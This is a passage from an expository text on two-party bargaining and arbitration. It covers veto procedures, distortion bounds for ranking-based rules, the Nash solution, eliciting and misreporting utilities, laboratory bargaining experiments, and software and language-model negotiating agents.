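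Laslier and colleagues also prove a converse. Under mild conditions on the parties' preferences over lotteries, these simultaneous vetoes can implement any Pareto-optimal rule that a one-shot procedure can implement. With two candidates, there is only one veto to assign, so one party decides alone, as the earlier argument requires.

In practice, however, the parties need to coordinate their vetoes. If two people rank five options identically and each vetoes two at the same time, both are likely to veto the two worst, which leaves a random draw among the top three. In the laboratory, only 71% of such games ended at the shared favourite, compared with 91% under shortlisting.

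Casting the vetoes gradually worked better still. The parties each veto one option simultaneously, see what the other vetoed, and continue with the remaining options. 96% of the subjects with identical rankings got their favourite this way. When party 1 ranked the options a, b, c, d, e and party 2 ranked them c, b, a, d, e, 74% of games ended at b, against 60% under shortlisting and 56% when subjects cast both vetoes at once. When the rankings were exact opposites, shortlisting did slightly better, with 82% of games ending at c against 76% for each of the other two methods.

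Gradual vetoes also treat the parties alike, whereas under shortlisting the first mover's advantage tended to grow as subjects gained experience. But if two options are left and each party prefers a different one, each vetoes the other's preferred option and a lottery decides the outcome.

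## What is lost when only rankings are known

On the managers' original list, the compromise rules and most of the procedures lead to candidate c, which is worth 4 to each manager. Both would prefer a coin toss between b and e, which is worth 5 to one and 6.5 to the other, but an arbitrator who has only the rankings cannot know this. Suppose party 1 valued a, b, c, d and e at 10, 9, 8, 2 and 1, and party 2 valued them at 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. The rankings would be the same, but both managers would prefer c, worth 8 to each, to the toss, worth only 5 and 6.

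The same uncertainty affects every Pareto-optimal outcome that is neither party's favourite. If both parties like the outcome almost as much as their favourites and care little for anything they rank below it, no lottery is better for both. If both find it barely better than disagreement, a coin toss between their two favourites is better for both. The same rankings are compatible with either case.

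### The same rankings, a different Nash solution

Nash's choice can also change while the rankings stay the same. Suppose party 1 values b at 5 instead of 9 and d at 3 instead of 2.

| Candidate | Worth to party 2 | Worth to party 1, before | Nash product, before | Worth to party 1, after | Nash product, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| b | 3 | 9 | 27 | 5 | 15 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
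| d | 8 | 2 | 16 | 3 | 24 |
| e | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Party 1 still ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e, but d now has the largest product of utilities. If the managers allow lotteries, Nash's solution moves from the 65/35 draw between b and e to a utility of 5.5 for each manager, which they can reach by tossing a coin between a and e. The unanimity compromise is c in both cases.

Any outcome x that is Pareto-optimal and better than disagreement for both parties could have the largest Nash product. If each party values x and everything it ranks above x at about 1, and everything it ranks below x at about 0, then x has a product of about 1. Every other outcome is below x in at least one ranking, so its product is about 0.

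Rankings determine which outcomes are Pareto-optimal and, if they include disagreement, which are individually rational. They do not show how large a concession is. Moving from a to b lowers party 1 by one place in its ranking with either set of numbers, but party 1 loses one point with the first set and five with the second. Rankings also do not show when a small sacrifice by one party would greatly help the other. With the first set, moving from c to b loses party 2 one point and gains party 1 five.

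### A worst-case measure

Computer scientists have tried to put a number on the loss. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, were interested in software agents that have exact utilities but vote by ranking the options. They defined the distortion of a rule as the largest possible value of

(highest total utility of any outcome) / (total utility of the outcome the rule picks),

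over all rankings and all utilities that fit them. A rule with a distortion of 3 always secures at least a third of the best possible total.

Adding up utilities requires a common scale. The usual assumption is that each party's utilities are never negative and sum to 1. Each manager's original utilities sum to 26, so we can keep the empty post at 0 and divide the other utilities by 26. Candidate b then has the highest total, 12/26, and c has 8/26. The ratio is 1.5, so hiring c loses a third of the best total.

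With other utilities, the loss could be much worse. Suppose each manager values their favourite at 0.97 and the other four candidates at 0.012, 0.009, 0.006 and 0.003. Candidate c is worth 0.009 to each, a total of 0.018, while either a or e has a total of 0.973, about 54 times as much. The four small values could be as small as we like, so the unanimity compromise has unlimited distortion.

A rule that always picks party 1's favourite does better on this measure. Let t be party 1's utility for its favourite. With m outcomes, t is at least 1/m, because a party's highest utility cannot be below its average. Any other outcome is worth at most t to party 1 and at most 1 to party 2, so the ratio is at most (t + 1)/t, which is at most m + 1. It reaches m + 1 if party 1 values all outcomes equally and party 2 cares only about its own favourite.

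No rule that always picks a definite outcome can guarantee a ratio better than m + 1. When the rankings are exact opposites, an outcome that is neither party's favourite might be worth nothing to either of them, and picking one party's favourite risks a ratio of m + 1. For the managers, the best guarantee is therefore a factor of 6, which they can get by letting one of them make every decision.

This result casts more doubt on the measure than it lends support to putting party 1 in charge. The total does not show how the parties share it, and a guarantee about the total gives a manager who can block an appointment no reason to accept a dictator. The factor of 6 also depends on the scale. If each party's favourite is worth exactly 1, as some researchers assume, always picking party 1's favourite gives a total of at least 1 out of a possible 2, so the distortion is 2 however long the list is.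 The unanimity compromise still has unlimited distortion on that scale, so the scaling does not cause its risk of choosing something that neither party much wants.

### What a coin toss guarantees

Tossing a coin between the two parties' favourite outcomes has a much better guarantee. Each party's expected utility is at least half of its utility from its favourite. No outcome gives either party more than its favourite does, so the expected total is at least half of the best possible total. This holds for any number of outcomes and doesn't require the utilities to sum to 1.

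The toss also guarantees at least a quarter of the largest possible Nash product, because each party's utility is at least half of its maximum. No rule that picks a definite outcome can guarantee any positive fraction when the rankings are exact opposites, because at least one party doesn't get its favourite. That party might find the pick worthless but value its own favourite, while the other party likes all the outcomes equally. The pick then has a product of 0, while the first party's favourite has a positive product.

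Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, give a method for finding the lottery with the lowest distortion for any given rankings, which we can use to check whether a more complicated lottery improves on the toss. They prove that it is enough to consider utilities where each party values its top few outcomes equally and the rest at zero. Each manager has five such patterns, depending on how many outcomes it values, so there are 25 combinations to check.

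For the managers' original rankings, the best lottery gives a and e a probability of 13/31 each, b and d 2/31 each, and c 1/31. Its distortion is 31/16, or about 1.94, compared with 2 for the simple toss. It reaches that ratio in three kinds of cases:

- Both managers value their top three equally, so c is best.
- One manager wants only their favourite and the other likes everyone equally, so that favourite is best.
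- One manager values their top two equally and the other their top four, so the first manager's second choice is best.

The best lottery barely improves on the toss. It gives c, the compromise candidate, only about a 3% chance, which guards against the possibility that neither manager wants c much. The compromise rules, by contrast, treat third place as equally good for both managers. If the managers refuse to hire by lot, they cannot have the guarantee.

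### Two parties are easier than many voters

Most published distortion results are for elections with any number of voters, and they look far worse than the figures for two parties. In the table, m is the number of outcomes, each party's utilities sum to 1, and the Nash product is written as a geometric mean so that groups of different sizes can be compared.

| Measure | Two parties | Any number of voters |
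|---|---|---|
| Total utility, definite outcome | m + 1 | grows in proportion to m² |
| Total utility, lottery | at most 2 | grows in proportion to √m |
| Nash product, lottery | at most 2 | grows in proportion to log m |
| Total utility, definite outcome, m = 5 | 6 | about 11.4 for the best known scoring rule |
| Total utility, lottery, m = 5 | at most 2 | between 2.30 and 2.47 |

Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain where the m² comes from in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*. Under plurality rule, which picks the outcome that most voters rank first, the winner may be the favourite of only 1/m of the voters and worth only 1/m to each of them. Its total value for n voters can then be as low as n/m², while another outcome's total is close to n, a ratio of about m². The distortion of any other rule that doesn't use randomness grows at least as fast. With two parties,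 an outcome that either party ranks first is the favourite of at least half the group, which removes one factor of m. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) confirms this pattern, giving plurality a distortion proportional to m times the smaller of n and m.

Lotteries help large groups because they can give weight to every sizeable minority's preferences. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found the first rule whose distortion grows only as √m, the slowest possible rate. They note that neglecting a large group's top choices is risky because that group may care strongly while everyone else is indifferent. The paper also establishes the log m rate for the Nash product, which needs no common scale.

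Growth rates are a poor guide to distortion on short lists, so exact figures for five outcomes are more useful. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues calculated them for scoring rules, which award points for each place in a voter's ranking. The best rule they found that elects the top scorer has a distortion of about 11.4. If the points instead determine each outcome's chance of winning a draw, the best rule has a distortion of about 2.47, and no lottery-based rule of any kind can get below 2.30. The toss between two favourites has a lower distortion, 2, because it only has to satisfy two people.

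Elections can also contain information that two rankings lack. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) assumes that votes are partly random and finds that this greatly changes which rules have low distortion. The Borda count, which awards points in equal steps down the ranking, has unbounded distortion in the standard model but bounded distortion in this one. If people with weak preferences are more likely to rank two options the wrong way round, a large number of votes gives some indication of how strong the preferences are, but one ranking from each of two managers does not.

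### When outcomes have locations

The example in which c's guarantee fails depends on both managers finding their third choice almost worthless, which is impossible in some problems. For example, the parties may be choosing a site for a new office, and each wants it as close to home as possible. The aim is then to keep the total distance low.

Let x be any Pareto-optimal site, such as the unanimity compromise, and let y be the site with the smallest total distance. At least one party likes x at least as much as y. Suppose party 1 does, and let d1 and d2 be the two parties' distances.

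1. Party 1 lives at least as close to x as to y, so d1(x) ≤ d1(y).

2. Party 2 can reach x by going to y, then to party 1's home, and then to x. The direct route is no longer than this detour, so d2(x) ≤ d2(y) + d1(y) + d1(x), which is at most d2(y) + 2d1(y).

3. Adding the two gives a total for x of at most 3d1(y) + d2(y), which is no more than three times the total for y.

The total distance to the compromise is therefore never more than three times the minimum, however many sites there are. Anshelevich and colleagues report that 3 is the best possible guarantee for rules that pick a definite outcome in elections of this kind, with any number of voters. The argument applies to political positions or technical standards if each party's dislike of an outcome grows in proportion to some distance from its ideal. That assumption is less plausible for job candidates, whose differences may have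 nothing to do with distance.

An arbitrator may not know which assumption holds. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) presents a voting rule that picks a definite outcome and comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee under both assumptions. With many voters, an arbitrator can therefore use rankings to make a reasonable choice without first deciding which assumption holds.

### A few questions about strength

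An arbitrator who already has the rankings may need only a little more information. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) shows that asking each voter only how much their favourite outcome is worth to them reduces the distortion to the smaller of the number of voters and the number of outcomes. For two parties, that is 2. The arbitrator picks the favourite with the higher value, V. Neither party values any outcome above V, so no outcome can have a total value above 2V.

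This does what the coin toss does, but without a lottery. However, the answers have to be on the same scale. Dividing each party's utility for its favourite by its total utility makes the answers comparable, but only by assuming that both totals are equal. Setting the utility of both favourites to 1 makes the question pointless, because the answers are then always equal.

With many voters, further questions continue to help. Ebadian and Shah prove that asking each voter a small fixed number of questions, λ, can keep the distortion to about the λth root of the same figure. So when there are more voters than outcomes, two questions each reduce the distortion to around √m, which the best lotteries achieve with no questions.

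Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* why few such questions are needed when the ranking is known. Utilities never rise as we go down the list, so we can find the last outcome worth at least half as much as the favourite by repeatedly halving the part of the list that might contain it. With 100 outcomes, this takes about seven questions. Repeating the search for other fractions approximates all the utilities. This keeps the distortion below a constant, however long the list, with a number of questions that grows only as (log m)². If the answers are wrong by at most a constant factor, the guarantee also worsens by only a constant factor.

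To show that c is a poor choice, the arbitrator need only ask each manager whether they prefer c for certain or a coin toss between their own favourite and an empty post. Both choose the toss, which is worth 5 to each of them, while c is worth 4. Each also prefers the other's favourite to an empty post, so both must prefer a toss between a and e to hiring c. The arbitrator learns this without asking for any utility numbers or comparing one manager's utility with the other's.

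Similar questions can settle which of two candidates has the larger Nash product. Suppose party 1 prefers a 60% chance of b, and otherwise an empty post, to c for certain. Then u1(b) is greater than u1(c)/0.6. Suppose party 2 prefers b for certain to a 60% chance of c. Then u2(b) is greater than 0.6 × u2(c). Multiplying the two inequalities shows that b has the larger product. Both managers would give these answers with their original utilities. If the probability were 90%, however, party 2 would prefer the chance of c, and the two answers would not settle which product is larger.

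An arbitrator might also be able to estimate the parties' utilities from past negotiations. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) looks for rules that benefit from accurate predictions without losing much of their worst-case guarantee when the predictions are wrong. Whether the parties would answer questions honestly is a separate problem.

### How many outcomes are usually left

The managers' rankings are an extreme case because they are exact opposites. When two parties' rankings are unrelated, most outcomes on a long list are worse for both parties than some alternative, and a reasonable rule can ignore those outcomes.

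Suppose two parties rank m outcomes independently, with every ranking equally likely. Go down party 1's list from the top. The outcome in kth place is Pareto-optimal exactly when party 2 prefers it to all k − 1 outcomes above it, since those are the only ones party 1 likes better. Each of these k outcomes is equally likely to be party 2's favourite among them, so the probability is 1/k. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of Pareto-optimal outcomes:

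1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

If two parties rank the outcomes independently and at random, the expected number of Pareto-optimal outcomes is about 2.3 for five outcomes, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. The number rises quickly with more parties, reaching about 14 for three parties and 100 outcomes. O'Neill (1981) studied this problem for any number of parties in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games*. *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games* also credits O'Neill with working out the whole distribution.

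Given party 1's ranking of five candidates, party 2 has 120 possible rankings, and only the exact reverse of party 1's makes all five candidates Pareto-optimal. In 24 of the 120 cases, the parties share a favourite and have nothing to bargain over. In another 50, only the two favourites are Pareto-optimal. So in about 62% of cases, every Pareto-optimal candidate is at least one party's favourite, and the unanimity compromise cannot select a candidate whom neither party much wants.

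The compromise also tends to be high on both lists. With 100 outcomes and random rankings, there is about an even chance that it is among the top eight for both parties. If the rankings are exact opposites, one party gets its 50th choice and the other its 51st.

These figures make the worst-case results less alarming, but even when only the two favourites remain, the rankings don't show which party cares more. Random rankings also describe many negotiations poorly. Parties with similar tastes will have even fewer Pareto-optimal outcomes to choose from. In other negotiations, someone may have removed the obviously inferior options before the talks began, leaving a short list of mostly Pareto-optimal outcomes. And when two people divide a sum of money, every full division is Pareto-optimal, because one person can gain only if the other loses.

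## Whether strength of preference can be measured and honestly reported

An arbitrator who knew the managers' utilities could avoid hiring c when both managers would rather toss a coin between a and e. But the managers would first have to answer the questions that define those utilities, and answer them honestly.

### Asking for indifference probabilities

Roth and Malouf (1982) note in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* that measuring someone's utility for an outcome requires finding the probability at which they are indifferent between that outcome and a lottery over their best and worst outcomes. Each manager's scale runs from the empty post to their favourite candidate, so four probabilities remain to be found.

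An arbitrator can find each probability by repeated halving. Party 1 first chooses between b for certain and a 50% chance of a, with an empty post otherwise. If it prefers b, the next offer is a 75% chance of a, and so on. Seven choices narrow the range to less than one percentage point, so the four candidates other than a take 28 choices. By comparison, ranking all five candidates takes at most seven comparisons.

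The gap between the number of choices needed to measure utilities and the number needed to rank outcomes narrows as the list grows. With 100 outcomes that are all better than disagreement, finding 99 probabilities at seven choices each takes 693 choices. Ranking the same outcomes can take 525 comparisons or more, because there are about 2⁵²⁵ possible rankings and no comparison is sure to rule out more than half of those that remain.

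The managers don't need answers this precise. After only four choices per candidate, or 16 for each manager, the arbitrator would know that b's Nash product is at least 0.218, on a scale where each manager's favourite is worth 1, and that no other candidate's could be above 0.204. The number of questions is therefore a weak objection to cardinal utilities. A stronger objection is that the questions are strange, since managers never choose between one candidate and a 94% chance of another.

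### Inconsistent answers

Suppose a manager prefers getting b for certain to an 80% chance of a. If an empty post is worth 0 and a is worth 1, then b must be worth more than 0.8. Suppose the manager also prefers a 20% chance of a to a 25% chance of b. Then b must be worth less than 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so no utility function fits both choices. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to this kind of inconsistency in 1953, and many people make such choices when the prizes are sums of money.

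Reported preferences also depend on the form of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people may choose one gamble over another and yet bid more for the one they rejected. They suggested that bidders start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, while people choosing between gambles have no such starting point. They did not insist on calling these reversals irrational, but they thought the reversals cast doubt on expected utility as a description of behaviour. An arbitrator should at least ask both managers the same kind of question.

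Inconsistency affects some recommendations more than others. If party 2's value for b were measured as 4 instead of 3, b would still have the largest Nash product on the list. But if the managers allow lotteries, the same change would reduce the probability of hiring e under Nash's solution from about 35% to 23%.

### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Even consistent answers leave a dispute about what the numbers measure. Suppose two people both feel that b is exactly halfway between an empty post and a. One is indifferent between b and a 50% chance of a. The other dislikes uncertainty and is indifferent only when the chance of a is 70%. So their utilities for b are 0.5 and 0.7. Critics conclude that these utilities mix how much people want something with how they feel about gambling.

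Defenders reply that "halfway" means little until someone explains how to check it. If the cautious person turns down a 60% chance of a because an empty post would be a disaster, perhaps the empty post is further below b than that person first said. Critics can answer that people can compare differences without any gamble, for example by judging whether the step from an empty post to b is larger than the step from b to a. If such judgements are consistent, they produce a second scale, which need not match the one from lotteries. We can't tell from choices among lotteries which of the two scales measures strength of preference.

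The dispute may not matter for predicting a negotiation. In the contest of threats behind Nash's solution, each party's success depends on how much risk of a breakdown it will accept, whatever its reasons. The dispute matters more to an arbitrator who wants to be fair. In the tariff talks, the country with utility √t gets a tariff of one third instead of one half. If the square root reflects only a dislike of gambling, Nash's rule penalises the country for something with no obvious bearing on what it deserves.

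### Lying about attitude to risk

An arbitrator who applies Nash's rule to reported utilities gives the parties a reason to misreport them. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed this problem for the division of a single good. Everyone knows that both parties want more of the good, so they cannot lie about how they rank the possible divisions, but they can lie about their attitudes to risk.

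Suppose the parties divide one unit of a good and get nothing if they disagree. Each may report any smooth, increasing utility function that is concave, meaning that each extra bit of the good adds no more utility than the one before. A party with such a function is never risk-seeking. Let x be party 1's share, and set the utility of getting nothing to 0.

1. At Nash's solution, a tiny transfer changes both reported utilities by the same percentage, so u1′(x)/u1(x) = u2′(1 − x)/u2(1 − x), where u′ is the rate at which utility rises.

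2. For any concave function, u(x) is at least x·u′(x), so u′(x)/u(x) is at most 1/x. A straight line, u(x) = x, reaches this limit at every x.

3. A party that reports a straight line therefore claims the largest possible percentage gain from a slightly bigger share. Whatever the other party reports, no other permitted report gets it more.

Both parties report linear utilities, so the rule splits the good equally. The country with utility √t would report t instead, which would raise the tariff from one third to one half. The arbitrator asks for cardinal information, but the parties' true attitudes to risk have no effect on the result.

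The result depends on barring the parties from reporting risk-loving utility functions. Suppose the parties can't use lotteries and may report any powers of their shares, xʳ and (1 − x)ˢ, as their utilities. Party 1 then gets r/(r + s), so each party can always increase its share by reporting a higher power.

When parties choose from a list of candidates, exaggeration has no natural stopping point. Suppose party 1 answers honestly and party 2 reports 10 for e and less than 1 for everyone else, keeping its true ranking. Candidate e then has the highest Nash product, 10, and wins instead of b. Party 1 can respond by exaggerating its preference for a, and each party can keep lowering its reported value for the other's favourite. Parties can also lie about rankings, as when party 2 pretends that it would refuse a and b, but a finite list allows only finitely many such lies.

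Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) extended the analysis to several goods and to a class of rules that includes Nash's and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Sobel considered a market in which the parties have equal incomes and prices adjust until purchases use up exactly the available goods. Every allocation that this market can produce from the parties' true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game. These allocations depend on how each party ranks bundles of goods, but not on its attitude to risk.

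### When only the value of disagreement is private

Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, prove a limit that applies to every procedure, not only to Nash's solution. In their example, two people must decide who gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. Suppose the 25 cents are worth as much to party 1 as a 40% chance of the dollar, and as much to party 2 as a 25% chance. If both know this, Nash's solution gives party 1 the dollar with probability 57.5%. But if nobody can check these figures, party 1 has an obvious reason to claim 40% whatever the true figure is.

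Their main theorem makes the following assumptions.

- Two parties choose from a finite list of agreements and may use lotteries. Each knows the other's utilities for all the agreements but not how much the other would mind disagreement.
- Each party's value for disagreement is one of finitely many numbers. The parties share the same initial beliefs about how likely each combination is, and every combination has some chance of being true.
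- Each party would rather have no deal than the other's favourite agreement, but some lottery over agreements is always better for both than no deal.
- The frontier is a straight line, as it is when the only possible agreements are the two favourites.
- The procedure gives neither party a reason to lie if the other is honest, and its result is always Pareto-optimal.

Under these conditions, a party's expected utility cannot depend on how much that party values disagreement. In the dollar example, a procedure that also treats the parties alike must give each an even chance.

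The reason is simplest when the two parties' values are statistically independent. A Pareto-optimal procedure never ends in disagreement, so a party that minds disagreement a lot and one that hardly minds it would judge a report the same way, by the chance it gives them of each agreement. If one report led to better chances, both would make it.

When the values are correlated, van Damme and Lang treat the reports as moves in a game. They scale the utilities so that the parties' payoffs always add up to 1, which makes one party's gain the other's loss. Party 1 can guarantee itself some v, and party 2 can guarantee itself 1 − v. Party 1 must therefore expect at least v whatever its value for disagreement. It cannot expect more than v in any case, because its average would then exceed v and party 2's would fall below 1 − v, which party 2 can prevent.

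With a bent frontier, the conclusion still holds if the values are independent or if one party has at most two possible values. It can fail if each has three or more. In van Damme and Lang's counterexample, a compromise is worth 0.7 to each party. Each party is either strong or weak and is almost certain that the other is the opposite. A strong party expects about 0.75 and a weak one about 0.58. If a weak party pretended to be strong, the other would probably claim to be strong too. One party would then get everything, which is worth only about 0.5 on average.

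The result may also not hold with three parties, or when some combinations of values are impossible. The parties can also avoid it by accepting a small risk that the talks fail. Suppose party 1 can choose between an even chance of the dollar and an option that ends the talks without a deal 5% of the time and otherwise gives it a 51% chance of the dollar. If disagreement is worth 0.4 to party 1, the second option is worth 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.51, or about 0.505, so party 1 takes it. If disagreement is worth 0.25, that option is worth about 0.497, and party 1 prefers the even chance. Its choice reveals how much it minds disagreement, but only because the talks sometimes fail. Van Damme and Lang object that the parties would then renegotiate, since both know that a better agreement is available.

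Van Damme and Lang use "intensity of preference" in the theorem to mean only how much a party dislikes disagreement. They assume that everyone already knows how strongly each party prefers one agreement to another, so they leave open whether an arbitrator could get the managers to reveal how much better b is than c. The managers also fail the third condition, because each would accept the other's favourite. But the simple argument for independent values still applies to them if they keep private only how much they would mind an empty post.

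Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) advises negotiators to improve their best alternative to an agreement. Van Damme and Lang consider this advice incomplete, because a better alternative that is private information may not improve the deal.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Experimenters testing Nash's theory have to know their subjects' utilities. In 1979 Roth and Malouf found a way to avoid asking for them. Two players divided lottery tickets, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal cash prize. Without an agreement, both got nothing. If winning is worth 1 to a player and losing 0, then 40% of the tickets is worth 0.4, whatever the prize and the player's attitude to risk.

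Changing a prize therefore changes only the unit of that player's utility, so scale invariance requires the division of tickets to stay the same. Players bargained anonymously through computer terminals and played four games against different opponents. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, and in eight each player knew only their own. The table shows player 1's average share of the tickets minus player 2's, in percentage points.

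| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Most tickets player 2 could get | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Nash's solution predicts a difference of zero in every row. Equal expected winnings would require a difference of 50 points in the last two rows. Players who knew only their own prizes behaved much as Nash predicted, but those who knew both players' prizes moved substantially towards equal expected winnings.

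A defender of Nash can say that the tickets no longer measured utility in the second case, because a player who resents the other's larger prize cares about more than their own chance of winning. The experiment is therefore evidence against scale invariance only if people care solely about their own prize.

The 1982 experiment is harder to explain this way. Forty-six pairs divided chips worth one or three cents each, and in some conditions each player knew only the value of their own chips. In two of the four games, player 1 could get at most 150 chips and gave up two for every chip player 2 received. If each extra cent matters equally to a player at these small amounts, Nash's solution gives 75 chips to player 1 and 37.5 to player 2. Players who didn't know what the other's chips were worth took about 50 each. They seem to have equalised the number of chips, the only quantity both could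 see.

When both players knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much as player 1's, 37 of the 41 Pareto-optimal agreements gave them equal chips, equal money, or something in between. But most pairs accepted inequality when it helped one player without hurting the other. In a separate game, player 1 could get up to 60% of the lottery tickets and player 2 up to 30%, and 17 of 19 pairs agreed on 60% and 30% rather than 30% each.

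### Equal or larger payments

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, had 112 people play 22 bargaining games with changing partners. In each game, partners had two minutes to agree on one of two or three fixed pairs of payments, measured in points worth five pence each. They could chat and change their proposals freely, but got nothing if they failed to agree.

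In the games below, two options were unequal and differed only in which player got more. For example, one gave 40 points to player 1 and 120 to player 2, and the other reversed the amounts.

| Equal option | Unequal options | Pairs choosing the equal option | Nash's rule, if utility equals own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 40 and 120 | 94.6% | equal |
| 70 each | 40 and 120 | 83.0% | equal |
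| 60 each | 40 and 120 | 78.6% | unequal |
| 50 each | 40 and 120 | 46.4% | unequal |
| 50 each | 40 and 70 | 71.4% | unequal |
| 50 each | 40 and 240 | 36.4% | unequal |

If players care only about their own points, then in all six games each ranks the unequal option that favours them first, the equal option second and the other unequal option last. The unanimity compromise therefore always picks the equal option, and so does the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Yet the share of pairs choosing that option fell from 95% to 36%, so the sizes of the payments influenced real bargains. Nash's rule doesn't fit the results well either, since it predicts a sudden switch between 70 and 60 points.

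The case against rankings isn't conclusive, because some players may have cared about their partner's points as well as their own. Such a player may prefer a split of 40 points for themselves and 240 for their partner over 50 points each, and then the rankings do change between games. Galeotti and colleagues find that a population with varied attitudes toward their partners' points can explain the gradual decline under either Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

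Another result fits the compromise rules better. When the researchers removed one of the unequal options, the share of pairs choosing the equal one fell from 39.6% to 35.0% on average across all the games, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The equal option apparently appealed partly because it was in the middle. The effect did not appear in every game, and the average difference was only just statistically significant.

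Many pairs also invented a lottery. In a quarter of the games with two unequal options that mirrored each other, they played rock-paper-scissors by chat to decide who would get the larger payment, and they almost always honoured the result even though it wasn't binding. But players were not willing to let chance settle disagreements in general, and used the method in only 1.9% of games with a single unequal option.

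### Software that has to guess its user's utilities

A negotiating program has to learn what its user wants before it can bargain. Designers long avoided this problem by giving the program a complete utility function. In 2019, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an international tournament, instead gave each agent only a ranking of a limited number of possible agreements (*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2019*, 2019). According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* (2021), the 2020 challenge was to design an agent that could ask its user for more information during the negotiation.

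A ranking of whole agreements can reveal more than a ranking of five candidates if the agreements have several parts. Suppose a program assumes that a buyer's utility is w times a price score plus (1 − w) times a delivery score, both scored from 0 to 1. The buyer ranks a deal that scores 0.5 on price and 0 on delivery above a second deal that scores 0 on price and 1 on delivery. Then 0.5w is greater than 1 − w, so w is above about 0.67. If the buyer also ranks the second deal above one that scores 0.25 on price and 0 on delivery, then w is below 0.8, so two comparisons have narrowed the weight to between about 0.67 and 0.8.

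Utilities inferred from a ranking depend on the assumed formula, since their squares would fit the same ranking. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-Based Utility Models* (Leahu and colleagues, 2019) turns a ranking into random utility values whose spread reflects uncertainty about the user's utilities. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) instead searches for the single user model that best fits a partial set of preferences. The paper's agent outperformed winners of earlier competitions, both for its own user and for the two sides together.

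Users can describe their preferences to language models in ordinary words. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) tests this by simulating decision-makers who each have a table of utilities but never reveal it. They only react to proposed solutions, some in vague, qualitative language. Because the researchers have these tables, which they would not have for real users, they can measure how good the final decision is.

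Knowing the other side's preferences is also not enough to secure a good deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents what the other side wanted in negotiations over several issues. The agents represented this information accurately and early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals, and they often conceded what the other side valued without securing what they themselves valued most in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, not on the utility weights. Making agents state what they wanted in exchange for each concession did not make the agreements more efficient.

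More capable models may reduce the problem. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 study of supply-chain bargaining, measures agents that have private information against a calculation of what rational bargainers would do. The more capable models realised more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse for them than no deal.

A user has good reason to be honest with their own agent. The agent still has to decide what to tell the other side, and the more it knows about the user's preferences, the more it can give away. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training language-model agents to protect their users in this situation. A judging model gives each exchange one of four scores, from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent made progress and whether it preserved the user's negotiating position. These scores do not measure how strongly the user prefers one agreement to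 another.
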